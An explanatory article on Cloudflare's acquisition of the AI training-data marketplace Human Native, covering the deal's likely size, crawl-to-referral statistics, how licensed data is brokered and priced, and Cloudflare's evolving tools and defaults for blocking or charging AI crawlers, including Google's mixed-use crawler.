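# Cloudflare's acquisition of the AI data marketplace Human Native

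## The acquisition and the problem it was meant to solve

On 15 January 2026, the US internet company Cloudflare announced that it had bought Human Native, a London start-up that ran a marketplace where publishers and other rights holders could license their material for a fee to companies building AI models or products. The purchase was part of Cloudflare's wider attempt to create a market in which AI developers pay for the web pages they copy.

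Cloudflare runs a worldwide network of servers that sit between websites and their visitors, speeding up the delivery of pages and filtering out attacks. Roughly a fifth of all websites use the network, according to PPC Land's *crawl to referral ratio*, an explainer from a trade publication on digital marketing. Every request for a page on one of those sites reaches Cloudflare first, whether it comes from a reader's browser or from an AI developer's software. Cloudflare can therefore block the request on the owner's behalf or respond with a price.

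In its press release, Cloudflare (2026) said that the Human Native team would help it build tools to prepare content so that AI developers could find, access and buy it. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's co-founder and chief executive, presented this as a second step. The year before, Cloudflare had let site owners control which automated visitors could reach their pages, and now it wanted a market in which content could be "discovered, priced, and purchased through transparent channels". James Smith, Human Native's co-founder and chief executive, said that his company had set out to get generative AI "out of its Napster era", a reference to the file-sharing service on which people copied music without paying around 2000.

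In *Human Native is joining Cloudflare*, the blog post published with the announcement, Allen and Smith described two projects already under way at Cloudflare. The AI Index would let websites notify AI developers when their pages change, and x402 is an open protocol that lets software pay for what it requests. Both projects began before the deal, so Cloudflare was adding people and know-how to a plan it already had.

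### Terms of the deal

The sale appears to have been completed, though the press release leaves some doubt. Cloudflare wrote that it "has acquired" Human Native, but the legal notice at the end lists the potential timing of the closing among the things still uncertain. That line was probably stock legal wording. (The dateline also misprints the year as 2025.) Human Native's lawyers used the same words, "has acquired", five days later in Orrick's *Human Native Acquired by Cloudflare to Facilitate Transparent Value Exchange* (2026), and on its blog Cloudflare (2026) lists Human Native's co-founder and chief executive as a senior director of product.

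Neither company announced a price, and SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare buys Human Native to strengthen licensed data access for AI developers* (2026) reported it as undisclosed. Cloudflare's accounts still allow a rough estimate. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, Cloudflare (2026) reported spending $9.1 million in cash on all acquisitions, net of the cash those companies held. That total may cover more than one deal, since Cloudflare's *Press releases* shows that it also bought Astro, a web development business, in the same week as Human Native. For comparison, Cloudflare's *Form 10-K* for 2025 lists two earlier purchases, at $57.4 million for Replicate, a platform for running AI models, and $28.0 million for Kivera, a cloud security company. Its note on business combinations has no entry for Human Native, which Cloudflare bought after the year had ended.

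The balance sheet supports a similar conclusion. Goodwill, the part of a purchase price that buyers cannot assign to particular assets, rose by $6.9 million over the quarter. Intangible assets such as acquired software fell by $3.5 million, but Cloudflare wrote off $7.2 million of them, which implies that it added about $3.7 million. Together, these additions total just under $11 million for everything Cloudflare bought that quarter. If the Human Native deal closed in that period, its recorded price was probably no higher than that, and perhaps a good deal lower. Shares or bonuses promised to the team for staying would normally count as pay, so these figures would not include them. Even so, this was a small purchase for a company with quarterly revenue of $640 million, and it looks more like hiring a specialist team than taking over a large business.

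### How AI developers use web pages

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. It requests a page much as a browser would, saves the text, and follows its links to other pages, where it does the same. Search engines have built their indexes this way since the 1990s. AI developers use crawlers too, and whether a site can expect anything in return depends on what the crawler's operator does with the copy.

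To train a model, a developer runs very large amounts of text through it and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts text well. The finished model answers from those numbers without needing the original pages again. It usually has no record of which pages contributed to an answer, so it cannot reliably send a reader to the source.

Retrieval happens later, when somebody asks a question. Software looks up relevant pages and passes their text to the trained model, which uses it to write the answer. The developer knows which pages the software retrieved, so it can cite and link to them. Agents, which are programs that act on the web for a person, open pages in a similar way while they shop or fill in forms.

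Retrieval is growing quickly from a small base. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) puts crawling for search and answers at 11.6% of requests from AI bots in October 2026, up from 2.6% in January. Training made up 43.8%, almost unchanged since the start of the year, and mixed-use crawlers, which collect pages for several purposes, made up 39.2%. SEOmator, which sells search-optimisation tools, compiled the report from Cloudflare's public traffic data.

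Mixed-use crawlers put site owners in an awkward position because one copy of a page may feed both a search index, which brings visitors, and an AI model, which does not. The largest example is Googlebot, Google's main crawler. In its review of 2025, Cloudflare reported that Googlebot crawled for both search and AI training and made 4.5% of all requests for web pages on its network, compared with 4.2% for all other AI bots combined.

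### The older bargain

According to Allen and Smith, the open web ran for about 30 years on an exchange in which sites let search engines and social networks use their content and received visitors in return. The sites earned money from those visitors through advertising, subscriptions or direct support. No contract required search engines to send visitors, but they could hardly work without linking to pages, so the arrangement mostly held.

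An AI-written answer can satisfy readers without a visit to another website. The Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, studied the Google searches of 900 US adults in 2025. People clicked a link to a website in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, and in 15% of visits to pages without one. Google objected to the method and said the sampled searches did not represent its traffic. The pages with and without summaries also came from different searches. Summaries tend to appear for questions with a short factual answer, and people may click less often on those anyway. The study therefore supports the claim that readers click less when a summary is present, but it does not show how much of the gap the summaries caused.

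Traffic data from the same period support this but are not conclusive. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* reports that Google sent about 9% fewer visitors to news sites in March 2025 than in January. News traffic varies with events, so over such a short period a quieter March could account for some of the fall.

### Crawl-to-referral ratios

Cloudflare's preferred measure of the strain is the crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visitor the company sends back. *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* describes the method. Cloudflare counts the page requests that come from a company's crawlers, then divides by the number of page requests whose "referer" header (the web standard's spelling) names one of the company's sites. Browsers use this header to name the site where the user clicked a link. If a company's crawlers fetched 50,000 pages and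 its products sent 100 visitors, the ratio would be 500 to 1.

The best-known figures are badly out of date. They come from mid-2025, when Cloudflare publicised ratios of about 14 for Google, 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The table gives the monthly figures from Radar, Cloudflare's public statistics service, as PPC Land reports them for 2025 and SEOmator for 2026. Perplexity, the third company listed, runs an AI search service that answers questions and cites its sources.

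| Pages crawled per visitor sent | Jan 2025 | Jul 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 38,065 | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,091 | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 195 | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Google | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Anthropic's ratio fell about 99-fold between January and October 2026. SEOmator attributes this to Claude's products, which had begun to send readers to the sources they cite. Perplexity's ratio rose because its crawling grew far faster than its referrals. Its crawler made 0.18% of all AI bot requests in June and 2.57% in October. There is no usable figure for the French developer Mistral, whose ratio was 22 in January and 29,943 in July. Cloudflare counted no visitors from Mistral from August to October.

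OpenAI's jump in October is mostly a measurement error. Links in ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, stopped passing on the header that Cloudflare counts. SEOmator saw this on its own website, because ChatGPT also adds a tag to the addresses it links to. Tagged visits rose by 48% from September to October, while the share with the header dropped from about half in mid-September to almost none. September's ratio of 340 is a better guide, though it is probably still too high.

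The whole series has the same weakness, because visitors who click a link inside a phone or desktop app often arrive without the header. PPC Land therefore treats every published ratio as an upper bound. Its explainer adds, in the AI developers' defense, that a crawler that collects only training data cannot send visitors, yet Cloudflare counts its requests together with those of the same company's search crawler. A high ratio may therefore reflect heavy crawling for training data and say little about how many visitors the company's search product sends to publishers.

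These details matter because Cloudflare publishes the ratio and also sells tools to deal with the problem it measures. When Allen and Smith announced the acquisition, they wrote of tens of thousands of crawls for each human visitor. Anthropic was the only company in the table with a ratio that high that month, and by October its ratio had fallen below that level.

The case against Google is harder to make. In May 2025 Prince told CNBC that ten years earlier Google had crawled two pages for every visitor it sent, and that this had risen to six by late 2024 and 15 by that spring. Radar's monthly figures don't show a steady rise. The ratio was 3.8 in January 2025, spiked to 22.5 in April, and was 3.8 again in October 2026. PPC Land notes that Cloudflare has never explained how Prince's numbers and Radar's fit together. A flat ratio does not prove that publishers are as well off as before, since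 it would also stay flat if Google crawled less and sent fewer people. But the argument against Google has to rest on the evidence about clicks, not on this ratio.

Google's conduct still matters far more to most sites than any other company's. According to SEOmator's reading of Cloudflare Radar data, Google supplied 91% of the referrals Cloudflare counted in October 2026. Claude supplied 0.40% and ChatGPT 0.17%, though the ChatGPT figure is an undercount for the reason already given. AI assistants other than Perplexity and Mistral now send more visitors for each page they crawl than they did at the start of the year. But assistants as a group still send too few visitors to replace the readers a publisher might lose from search.

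### Three choices for a site owner

In the press release, Cloudflare said site owners can respond by blocking AI crawlers entirely, optimising their content so that AI systems find and use it easily, or offering it for sale. The company said it meant to support all three options.

The best choice depends on how the site makes money. A manufacturer that publishes product manuals gains if an assistant repeats them accurately, because it makes its money on the product. A newspaper sells the article itself, or the advertisements beside it, and loses revenue when people read the assistant's answer instead. Allen and Smith report that many Cloudflare customers want to be in every training set and every new search product, while others will allow access only for direct payment. According to SEOmator, shopping sites received 24.4% of all crawler traffic in October 2026, and news and publishing sites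 received 8.4%.

Website owners who want to sell content to AI developers must also be able to block their crawlers, because a developer has little reason to pay for a page it can fetch for free. Cloudflare's network could already recognise many crawlers and stop them before they reached a site.

Cloudflare lacked most of the other parts of a market. A server can identify who is requesting a page, but it can't determine how valuable the page is to a model, whether the owner holds the rights to everything on it, or which buyers want that kind of material. Human Native had worked on these problems. Allen and Smith describe its technology as turning disorganised text, video and other media into material that developers could search, understand and license. They also argue, as sellers, that buyers would gain, since crawling takes engineering time and computing power and brings back duplicates,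 spam and even illegal material. A clean, licensed collection might be worth paying for on those grounds alone.

The deal appealed to Cloudflare because it could become an intermediary between website owners, who were already its customers, and AI developers, to whom a marketplace would give it something to sell. The legal notice in Cloudflare's press release mentions plans to integrate Human Native's technology into Pay Per Crawl, the company's existing system for charging crawlers. When Cloudflare (2026) published its second-quarter results in August 2026, Prince told investors that the web's business model was changing and listed "payment rails" among the things the company was building for it.

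## Human Native's marketplace for licensed data

Human Native was 21 months old when Cloudflare announced the purchase. Companies House's *Company Overview for HUMAN NATIVE LTD*, from the UK's official register, gives the company's incorporation date as 2 April 2024. Co-founder James Smith, who became chief executive, has a doctorate in computer science and had spent a decade working on AI products at Google and its research lab DeepMind, according to Amsterdam Dance Event's conference speaker biography, *James Smith*. The other co-founder, Jack Galilee, had been a software engineer working on machine learning systems at Grail, a medical technology company.

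Smith traced the idea to a project at Google. In 2024 he told the start-up news site Maddyness that he had helped put the first DeepMind model on Android phones. Android had 3 billion users, but the team was short of good, safe and reliable data, which held the work back and made its effect hard to measure. When generative AI took off, Smith began to wonder why developers had no easy way to buy such data responsibly.

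Smith told Kahn (2024), in *Startup that wants to be the eBay for AI data*, that even developers who wanted to pay struggled to find out who held what data and whom to approach. Negotiations could also take so long that some developers feared rivals would overtake them while they did the right thing. Galilee said that a publisher or record label, for its part, would have to strike a separate deal with every AI developer.

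Two months after its founding, Human Native raised £2.8 million (about $3.6 million) in a seed round led by the London venture capital firms LocalGlobe and Mercuri. In UKTN's *Licensed AI data marketplace startup raises £2.8m*, LocalGlobe partner Ziv Reichert argued that case-by-case licensing was impractical and that developers could not keep scraping data and cleaning it afterwards. The investors hoped that a broker could make licensing routine.

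Human Native hired people who had arranged licensing deals manually. Madhav Chinnappa, who had run Google's partnerships with news organisations for 13 years, took charge of partnerships. Matt Hervey, an intellectual property lawyer, became head of legal and policy, and Tim Palmer, formerly of Disney and Google, joined as an adviser.

### How a brokered sale works

A television producer who wants to sell an archive of cookery programmes for AI training may not hold all the necessary rights. Smith told two committees of MPs in February 2025 that a programme's writers, producers and performers might all have to agree, along with the owners of any background music (House of Commons, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Even a Coke can on a table could need clearance. He said contracts had not mentioned AI training rights until about 18 months earlier, so for most archives somebody has to go back and ask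 for permission. Smith wanted the government to let owners license a work once they had made their best efforts to contact everyone involved.

Once owners had the necessary rights, Human Native helped them extract their material, clean it and prepare it for training. According to FinSMEs' *Human Native AI Raises £2.8M in Seed Funding* (2024), it also indexed, benchmarked and evaluated datasets. Indexing lets a buyer search a collection without watching all of it, while benchmarking gives some evidence of its quality. FinSMEs did not describe the tests, although Human Native based its price recommendations on this analysis. Owners could accept the suggested price or set another.

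The owner also chose which uses to allow. For example, a record label that would never license its songs for a song generator might license them for a tool that helps people learn the guitar. Music Technology UK's *Human Native AI*, an undated company profile, mentions developers working on mixing, music education and accessibility. Several developers wanted songs split into vocal and instrumental tracks, or recordings labelled by artist and genre. A label might have such files in its archive, but a web crawler would rarely find them.

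Once the terms were set, Human Native looked for a buyer and helped both sides agree a contract. It wanted to standardise the wording as far as possible, although Hervey expected that some commercial terms would always need individual negotiation. The company planned to earn a commission on each sale and to charge for tools that clean and manage data. Kahn did not say what rate of commission it would charge.

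The broker could also save work on delivery. Smith told the MPs that a developer wanting a package of UK news would normally negotiate with three or four companies, sign a different legal document with each, and build a separate technical connection to each to extract its articles. Human Native hoped to replace those connections with one. The saving grows with the number of parties. If ten developers each licensed the same 40 newspapers directly, they would need 400 agreements, compared with 50 if every developer and newspaper dealt only with a broker.

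Human Native could give the buyer a compliance report listing the data the buyer had licensed. Smith suggested that a developer could submit the report wherever the law required it to disclose its training data. But the report would cover only data licensed through Human Native, so a developer that had also scraped the web would have to account for that material itself.

### Payment and pooling

UKTN listed three ways for a buyer to pay: a share of revenue, a subscription or a charge per use. Under a revenue share, the owner earns more if the developer's product succeeds and little if it fails, and needs some way to check the developer's accounts. A subscription gives the owner a predictable income and suits a collection that keeps growing, such as a newspaper's. Charging per use ties the payment to demand but requires counting the uses. This is feasible with retrieval but rarely with training,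 where "use" would need a cruder definition, such as including the dataset in a training run.

Chinnappa told Kahn that large AI companies sign as few deals as they can, all of them with big media groups, a strategy he said he had helped to develop at Google. A local newspaper or specialist magazine has too little material to justify the lawyers' time. Human Native proposed to pool data from several such publishers into a package large or specialised enough to interest a buyer.

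Pooling makes it easier to find a buyer, but someone then has to divide the money. Splitting it by word count would favour whoever published most, while splitting it by quality would require a measure of quality that every member accepted. Smith described distributing payments as one of the hard parts of the business, and told the MPs that collective management organisations, which already collect royalties for large groups of creators, might play a big part.

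Owners also had to trust buyers to respect the limits they had set. In June 2024 FinSMEs reported that Human Native was developing tools to monitor AI systems for copyright infringement. But in February 2025 Smith told MPs that the company concentrated on what went into models and was not working on ways to detect copied material in their output. The company had apparently dropped or postponed the monitoring project, which left owners to rely on the contract.

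### Finding buyers and sellers at once

In October 2024, much of this was still a plan. The platform was in beta testing with selected customers, and the company had not disclosed whether it was earning any revenue. "It is not eBay yet," Palmer told Kahn. The company's staff were searching for datasets on behalf of AI companies, then doing much of the work needed to close a deal.

Some of that manual work was unavoidable, because a marketplace has to attract buyers and sellers at the same time. Owners have little reason to clear rights and clean an archive if nobody is waiting to buy it, and developers won't return to a catalogue that lacks what they need. Smith told Maddyness that this was the company's biggest challenge, since each side moved at its own pace. By finding datasets and buyers themselves, staff could arrange early sales before the catalogue was large enough to attract either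 side. However, each sale took up skilled people's time, which the marketplace was supposed to save.

Human Native had some advantages in its search for buyers. Kahn pointed out that start-ups with doubtful data might have trouble getting business insurance, and that copyright lawsuits could keep a developer in court for years. Developers of specialised models, such as those that draft legal contracts or help to design drugs, also needed expert material that they could not scrape because it hardly exists on the public web.

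The case for paying was weaker for material already on the web, and some in the start-up world did not want to strengthen it. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition, a lobby group that represented Human Native and other companies, sat beside Smith at the House of Commons hearing. She favoured a more permissive copyright regime, arguing that British start-ups had to compete with companies in the United States and Japan. Such a regime would have given many of Human Native's potential customers less need for a licence.

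Human Native's own figures do not show how many sales it completed. Its profile on Music Technology UK refers to a network of hundreds of AI developers and to hundreds of rights holders and developers "ready to licence content", but a business can sign up hundreds of interested parties and complete only a handful of sales. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition's *Copyright and AI Mythbuster* (May 2025) cited the growth of firms such as Human Native as evidence that licensing was feasible. The coalition was campaigning for AI companies to pay for creative work, however, and the existence of a broker shows only that its founders and investors expected a market.

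Smith's descriptions of particular customers are better evidence. He told MPs in February 2025 that Human Native was working with a very small UK start-up, founded in 2024, that was licensing data to improve its models. He also said it was talking to and working with some of the world's best AI labs, but he did not name any or mention a purchase. In Digiday's *Cloudflare’s Human Native acquisition signals a new content economy for publishers*, publishing consultant Scott Messer said he thought the company had found a niche among smaller developers that wanted good data and either cared about ethics or lacked the means to take content without permission. That fits the customers Smith described, but the developers that copy most of the web are larger.

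### The video company that threw away its data

Cloudflare cited one result when it bought Human Native. Allen and Smith wrote that a prominent UK video AI company had obtained better results with data from Human Native, thrown away its existing training data and decided to train only on licensed material from then on. They did not name the customer or publish any measurements.

Smith gave Digiday more detail about what is almost certainly the same customer. It had trained its models on video gathered from across the internet. Human Native then supplied it with material from UK production companies that had worked on Hollywood films. This material was organised and labelled far more thoroughly than anything the customer had used before. One of the production companies received an upfront payment and was promised a bonus if the customer reached certain revenue targets. The artists involved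 earned royalty-style payments when the customer used the datasets for training, under contracts modelled on film industry contracts.

According to Smith, AI companies in Human Native's earliest deals reached their revenue targets in less than 12 months, and the creators received the second instalment, a bonus that depended on the AI company's total revenue. This is the clearest sign that creators were paid, and more than once, but it is the seller's account and doesn't include sums. The bonus also doesn't prove that the data worked, since good salespeople or a booming market could have raised revenue.

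The technical claim is plausible, but it is hard to know what caused the improvement. The new footage was professionally made and carefully labelled as well as licensed, and a licence does not itself affect what a model learns. The developer could have separated the effects by training the same model on equal amounts of licensed and scraped video, both cleaned and labelled to the same standard. Without such a test, the result supports Smith's view that better-organised data makes better models, but it does not show that a developer must buy the data to get the benefit. The company may also have had legal reasons to discard scraped video, whatever its effect on quality.

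This case may not apply to Cloudflare's customers for another reason. Smith said the work kept the production company's studio busy between films and gave its staff steadier employment, which suggests its crews were making or preparing material for the AI company, not just handing over old footage. A developer that wants new, specialised video has to pay somebody to produce it. But most of what Cloudflare's customers could sell is already on public web pages, and developers may have copied it years ago.

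### Inside Cloudflare

In October 2024, well before the acquisition, Kahn named Cloudflare as a possible competitor to Human Native because Matthew Prince had talked about creating a similar marketplace. Buying the start-up gave Cloudflare a team that had already tried to run one.

The acquisition also promised to ease Human Native's shortage of buyers and sellers. Besides many website owners, Cloudflare serves nearly 80% of leading AI companies, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a July 2026 company blog post by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear. The deal introduced Human Native to these potential buyers, but they use Cloudflare for network services, which does not commit them to paying for training data.

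Smith joined Cloudflare's Emerging Tech & Incubation group. He and Allen wrote that the team would prepare content for AI developers and speed up the company's work on payments between machines. They did not say whether the existing marketplace would stay open. As of June 2026, Smith's author page on Cloudflare's blog listed only the acquisition announcement and did not connect him to any later product. This reveals little about his work, since product managers often build things that other people write about.

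In the July post, Weiss and colleagues recalled that Cloudflare had committed in 2025 to a marketplace where AI companies and content owners of all sizes could find each other, agree licences and work out what content was worth. They wrote that a year later a market for paid content had arrived, but the conditions for a "dynamic marketplace" were still forming. Their long review of the year's progress did not mention Human Native.

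The marketplace may become narrower if Cloudflare absorbs it. David Buttle, a media consultant who used to run platform strategy at the Financial Times, told Digiday that Cloudflare's system was "vendor locked", meaning only its customers could use it. He saw the purchase mainly as a way to improve Cloudflare's existing service and win more customers. A publisher can move its website to Cloudflare fairly easily, but a service built around web traffic has less to offer a film studio whose best material sits in an offline archive.

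### Pricing content

Prince had said he wanted a market that would price content and help buyers find it. Human Native's lawyers at Orrick wrote that the deal would let Cloudflare help creators set prices effectively. Six months later, Weiss and colleagues described content valuation as "still unresolved". They argued that buyers and sellers needed better ways to find and assess each other before prices could improve. They also said that most licences were still bespoke, which Reichert had complained about when he invested in Human Native two years earlier.

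Pricing is difficult partly because the same dataset is worth different amounts to different buyers. Separated vocal tracks might greatly improve a mixing tool but be useless to a model that drafts contracts. The value also depends on what the buyer already has, since a fifth newspaper's report of the same speech adds little to the first four. To measure exactly what a collection contributes, a developer would have to train its model once with the collection and once without it, which is far too expensive to do for every seller when the model is large.

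Copies available elsewhere online lower the price of data further. Tom Bowman, a media consultant and former BBC Studios executive, told Digiday that online distribution was "very leaky", and that if only a few publishers insisted on payment, AI companies might go around them. When copies are available, an owner can charge only for what they lack, such as reliable labels, early access or legal safety.

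Like Human Native, the company Created by Humans, which licenses authors' books to AI developers, could not say in January 2025 how much a writer might earn. Its co-founder Trip Adler called the worth of data "the billion dollar question" and gave no figures, according to Publishers Weekly's *Created by Humans Launches AI Rights Platform for Authors* (2025). He expected the opportunity to be bigger than ebooks or audiobooks, but said the company still had to work out market prices.

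The video deal combined a modest upfront payment with a bonus tied to revenue, so neither side had to know in advance what the footage was worth. Someone still had to choose the revenue targets, and the AI companies passed them so quickly that Smith told Digiday he would now ask for more aggressive terms. Even an experienced broker, working closely with both parties on a single valuable collection, had probably set the price too low, and a website with thousands of ordinary pages would have much less information on which to base a price.

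Cloudflare's argument for putting discovery first is reasonable, since prices tend to settle once many buyers can compare many sellers. But sellers may not list their content until they have some idea how much it will earn. Weiss and colleagues said Cloudflare was investing in "richer market intelligence" to help with this. Human Native had advertised market intelligence for pricing content as a service on its Music Technology UK profile.

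## Blocking AI crawlers so that access can be sold

Site owners must be able to block AI crawlers before they can charge for access, because a developer that can crawl a site for free has little reason to pay. Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, made this argument in Cloudflare's July 2025 press release, when the company began blocking AI crawlers by default. He said that ending free access opened the way to permission and partnership.

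Blocking mainly protects new pages and old pages whose current text an AI developer wants in order to answer users' questions. It also works better when many sites do it together, and Cloudflare could change the settings for a large part of the web at once.

Weiss and colleagues say this has already worked, and that publishers who controlled access created scarcity, gained leverage and got better deals. They count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but that count starts two years before the default block, and they don't compare publishers that blocked crawlers with those that didn't. Their claim that better information helps publishers negotiate is easier to accept, because Cloudflare's records show publishers which AI companies tried to fetch their pages and which pages those companies wanted most.

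### Asking a crawler and refusing it

Since the 1990s, site owners have stated their wishes about crawlers in robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on the site. To keep out GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, an owner writes one line naming the crawler and a second reading "Disallow: /", where the slash stands for the whole site. A compliant crawler fetches this file first and follows it. But the file can't stop a crawler whose operator ignores it, and the technical standard for robots.txt states that its rules are not a form of access control. In 2025, Cloudflare found the file on only 37% of the 10,000 most popular domains.

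Operators do ignore robots.txt, but how often is hard to measure. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses the sites had disallowed, according to PPC Land. Some operators also dispute that the file applies to them. In December 2025 OpenAI removed a commitment to robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User, the software that opens a page when a ChatGPT user asks for it, reasoning that a fetch started by a person is not automated crawling. Two months later Anthropic committed to following robots.txt with all three of its crawlers, including the one that fetches pages for users.

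A firewall on Cloudflare's network can enforce a site owner's decision to refuse a crawler. It checks each request against the owner's rules and sends blocked crawlers the status code 403, "Forbidden", instead of the page. The request never reaches the site's own server, according to a guide for publishers by the software company SoftwareSeni. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl system returns a price instead of a 403.

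A site owner who uses both robots.txt and a firewall can easily contradict themselves, for example by disallowing a crawler in robots.txt but letting it through the firewall. Lee writes in *Say it once*, a Cloudflare post from August 2026, that some crawlers treat such a mismatch as a reason to ignore the owner's wishes. Cloudflare's Bot Preference Sync addresses this by generating robots.txt rules from the owner's firewall settings. It adds them above any existing rules and updates them as new crawlers appear.

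### How Cloudflare recognises a crawler

Most crawlers identify themselves with a "user agent", a short text in each request that names the software that sent it. Anyone can copy that text, so a firewall needs other evidence. Many operators publish the internet addresses their crawlers use, so a request that carries Googlebot's name but comes from an address outside Google's list is probably fake.

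Cloudflare lists the crawlers it knows in a database called BotBase and assigns each one or more of 11 behaviours, such as search or price scraping. It calls a crawler "Verified" if the operator represents it honestly and doesn't abuse the access it gets. Until July 2026, Cloudflare let Verified crawlers in by default. According to Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*, the label now only makes a crawler eligible for access, and whether it gets in depends on the site owner's settings for its behaviour.

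Other operators disguise their crawlers as people using ordinary browsers. To catch them, Cloudflare has to look at traffic patterns, such as the speed of requests, the order in which pages are requested, and whether the connection's technical details match the browser named in the user agent. In 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots after documenting undeclared crawlers that used a generic browser's name. Perplexity denied training AI models. Cloudflare can never be certain from patterns alone, so a filter strict enough to catch every disguised crawler would also block some human readers.

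Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, replaces some of this guesswork with cryptography. A crawler's operator creates a pair of keys, publishes one on its website and keeps the other secret. The crawler uses the secret key to sign each request, and the signature covers details such as the name of the site being visited and an expiry time. Cloudflare fetches the published key and checks that the signature matches. An impostor that copies the crawler's name still cannot produce a valid signature. The operator can also move its crawler to new addresses, and Cloudflare will still recognize it.

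A Web Bot Auth signature proves who sent a request but doesn't show what the sender will do with the page. Operators that want to stay hidden can also leave their requests unsigned. The signature therefore helps a seller identify honest operators so it can bill them, but the site still needs other methods to catch the rest.

### The changing default

Cloudflare introduced a one-click block on AI bots in July 2024, according to The Decoder. Columbia Journalism Review explained that crawlers could still scrape a site if its owner did nothing. In July 2025 Cloudflare reversed this default for new domains, blocking AI training crawlers unless the owner chose to admit them. The block did not cover crawlers that combine training with search, so Googlebot still got through, according to Cloudflare's documentation page *Block AI Bots*.

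On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare replaced the single switch with separate controls for three kinds of behaviour: Search, Agent and Training. Customers on its free plan also have these controls. A chatbot that opens a page to answer a user's question counts as Agent, while a crawler that builds an index for later questions counts as Search.

Owners could allow each behaviour, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages where Cloudflare detected advertisements. Lee and Becker reasoned that an owner who puts an advertisement on a page wants a person to see it. They announced that from 15 September all new domains would block Training and Agent crawlers on pages with advertisements and allow Search crawlers everywhere. eWeek's *Deadline Set* listed a wider group affected: new customers, new sites belonging to existing customers, and free-plan users who had not changed their settings.

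Cloudflare revised that plan on 21 August, though many accounts still describe it as the current rule. Under Lee's version, new customers can tick a box saying that their domain earns money from pages with advertisements. Cloudflare then sets Training to "Disallow", which refuses training but lets approved search crawlers in. New customers who don't tick the box start with no blocks, and Lee mentions no default block on agents for anyone. Six days later, *Block AI Bots*, in Cloudflare's documentation, still described the July plan. The defaults in Lee's post are probably the ones in force, because the post is more specific and Cloudflare's September changes built on it.

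| Announcement | Default for new domains | Treatment of mixed-use crawlers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Block on Training | Exempt from the block |
| 1 July 2026, to start on 15 September | Block on Training and Agent on pages with advertisements | Same block as other Training crawlers |
| 21 August 2026 | "Disallow" for Training if the owner reports advertising income; otherwise no block | Access for search if the operator meets four conditions |
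| 15 September 2026 | No further change reported | Access for Google, Apple and Microsoft under "Disallow", none under "Block" |

For many new sites, this default is weaker than the 2025 one, which blocked training crawlers on every new domain. Lee says the reason is that site owners want different things. A furniture shop may want AI developers to train on its whole catalogue so that a chatbot recommends its sofas, while a publisher may want to stay in search but keep its articles out of models. Accommodating both is sensible, but it makes content less scarce, and Cloudflare had counted on scarcity to give publishers bargaining power.

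### Google's single crawler

Weiss and colleagues report that training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Mixed-use crawlers made over 36% of requests, and search-only crawlers and everything else made up less than 12%. These are shares of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare has identified, so they exclude human visitors and any crawler it failed to recognise. SEOmator's lower figure for October is a share of AI bot requests, so it can't be compared with the 52% to show a decline.

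The firewall is least useful against mixed-use crawlers such as Googlebot, because it can't control what Google does with a page after Googlebot collects it. OpenAI and Anthropic run separate crawlers for search and training, so a site owner can admit one and refuse the other. Refusing Googlebot means losing visitors from Google search, which most sites can't do without. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training but fewer than 1% block search.

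If a site owner disallows "Google-Extended" in robots.txt, Google promises not to train its Gemini models on the site's pages. Google-Extended is a label, not a separate crawler, so Googlebot still fetches the pages. The label also controls whether the Gemini app can use the pages in its answers, so an owner who disallows it may lose citations there. It does not cover AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results.

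According to Weiss and colleagues, Google has access to about twice as much information as leading AI companies because site owners can't easily opt in to its search results without also opting in to its AI products. Google plausibly does see more, since sites that block other crawlers still admit Googlebot. The factor of two is harder to judge because the post doesn't define "information" or name the companies in the comparison, and its note on methods refers only to Cloudflare's traffic statistics and a presentation to investors. Google also has to keep its search engine up to date, so it would probably crawl more pages than a typical AI developer even if no sites blocked crawlers.

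In July 2026 Cloudflare tried to make Google split its crawler. Lee and Becker said that from 15 September the strictest applicable rule would govern mixed-use crawlers. A site that blocked Training would also block Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* described this as an attempt to force Google and others to change their tactics. But any Cloudflare customer that kept its Training block would have dropped out of Google search. Cloudflare withdrew the plan before the deadline.

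### The "Accountable" arrangement

In August Lee set four conditions for operators whose crawlers do both search and training. They must:

1. respect a no-training preference in robots.txt, by whatever mechanism they choose;
2. let owners opt out of AI summaries;
3. show owners which individual pages they made available for training, and provide figures on search results;
4. show publicly that refusing training does not hurt a site's ordinary search results.

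On 15 September, Cloudflare introduced the label "Accountable" for mixed-use crawlers in *Have it both ways* (2026) and presented it as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. An operator that fails to meet the label's requirements loses access to sites that choose "Disallow".

On a site set to "Disallow AI Training", Cloudflare now publishes the refusal in robots.txt and lets the three mixed-use crawlers in for search. It blocks every other training crawler, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The "Block" setting is now much stricter and also shuts out the mixed-use crawlers. A newspaper with advertisements beside every article could disappear from Google even if it chose only "Block on pages with ads". Cloudflare changed existing Training blocks to "Disallow AI Training", so sites that had set one earlier did not lose their search listings.

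*Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google and Apple already honour training opt-outs, while Microsoft's support for the robots.txt rule is pending. Rijo reports that Microsoft is aiming for early 2027. Until Microsoft adds support, Bing will not follow the rule that a site owner publishes by choosing "Disallow".

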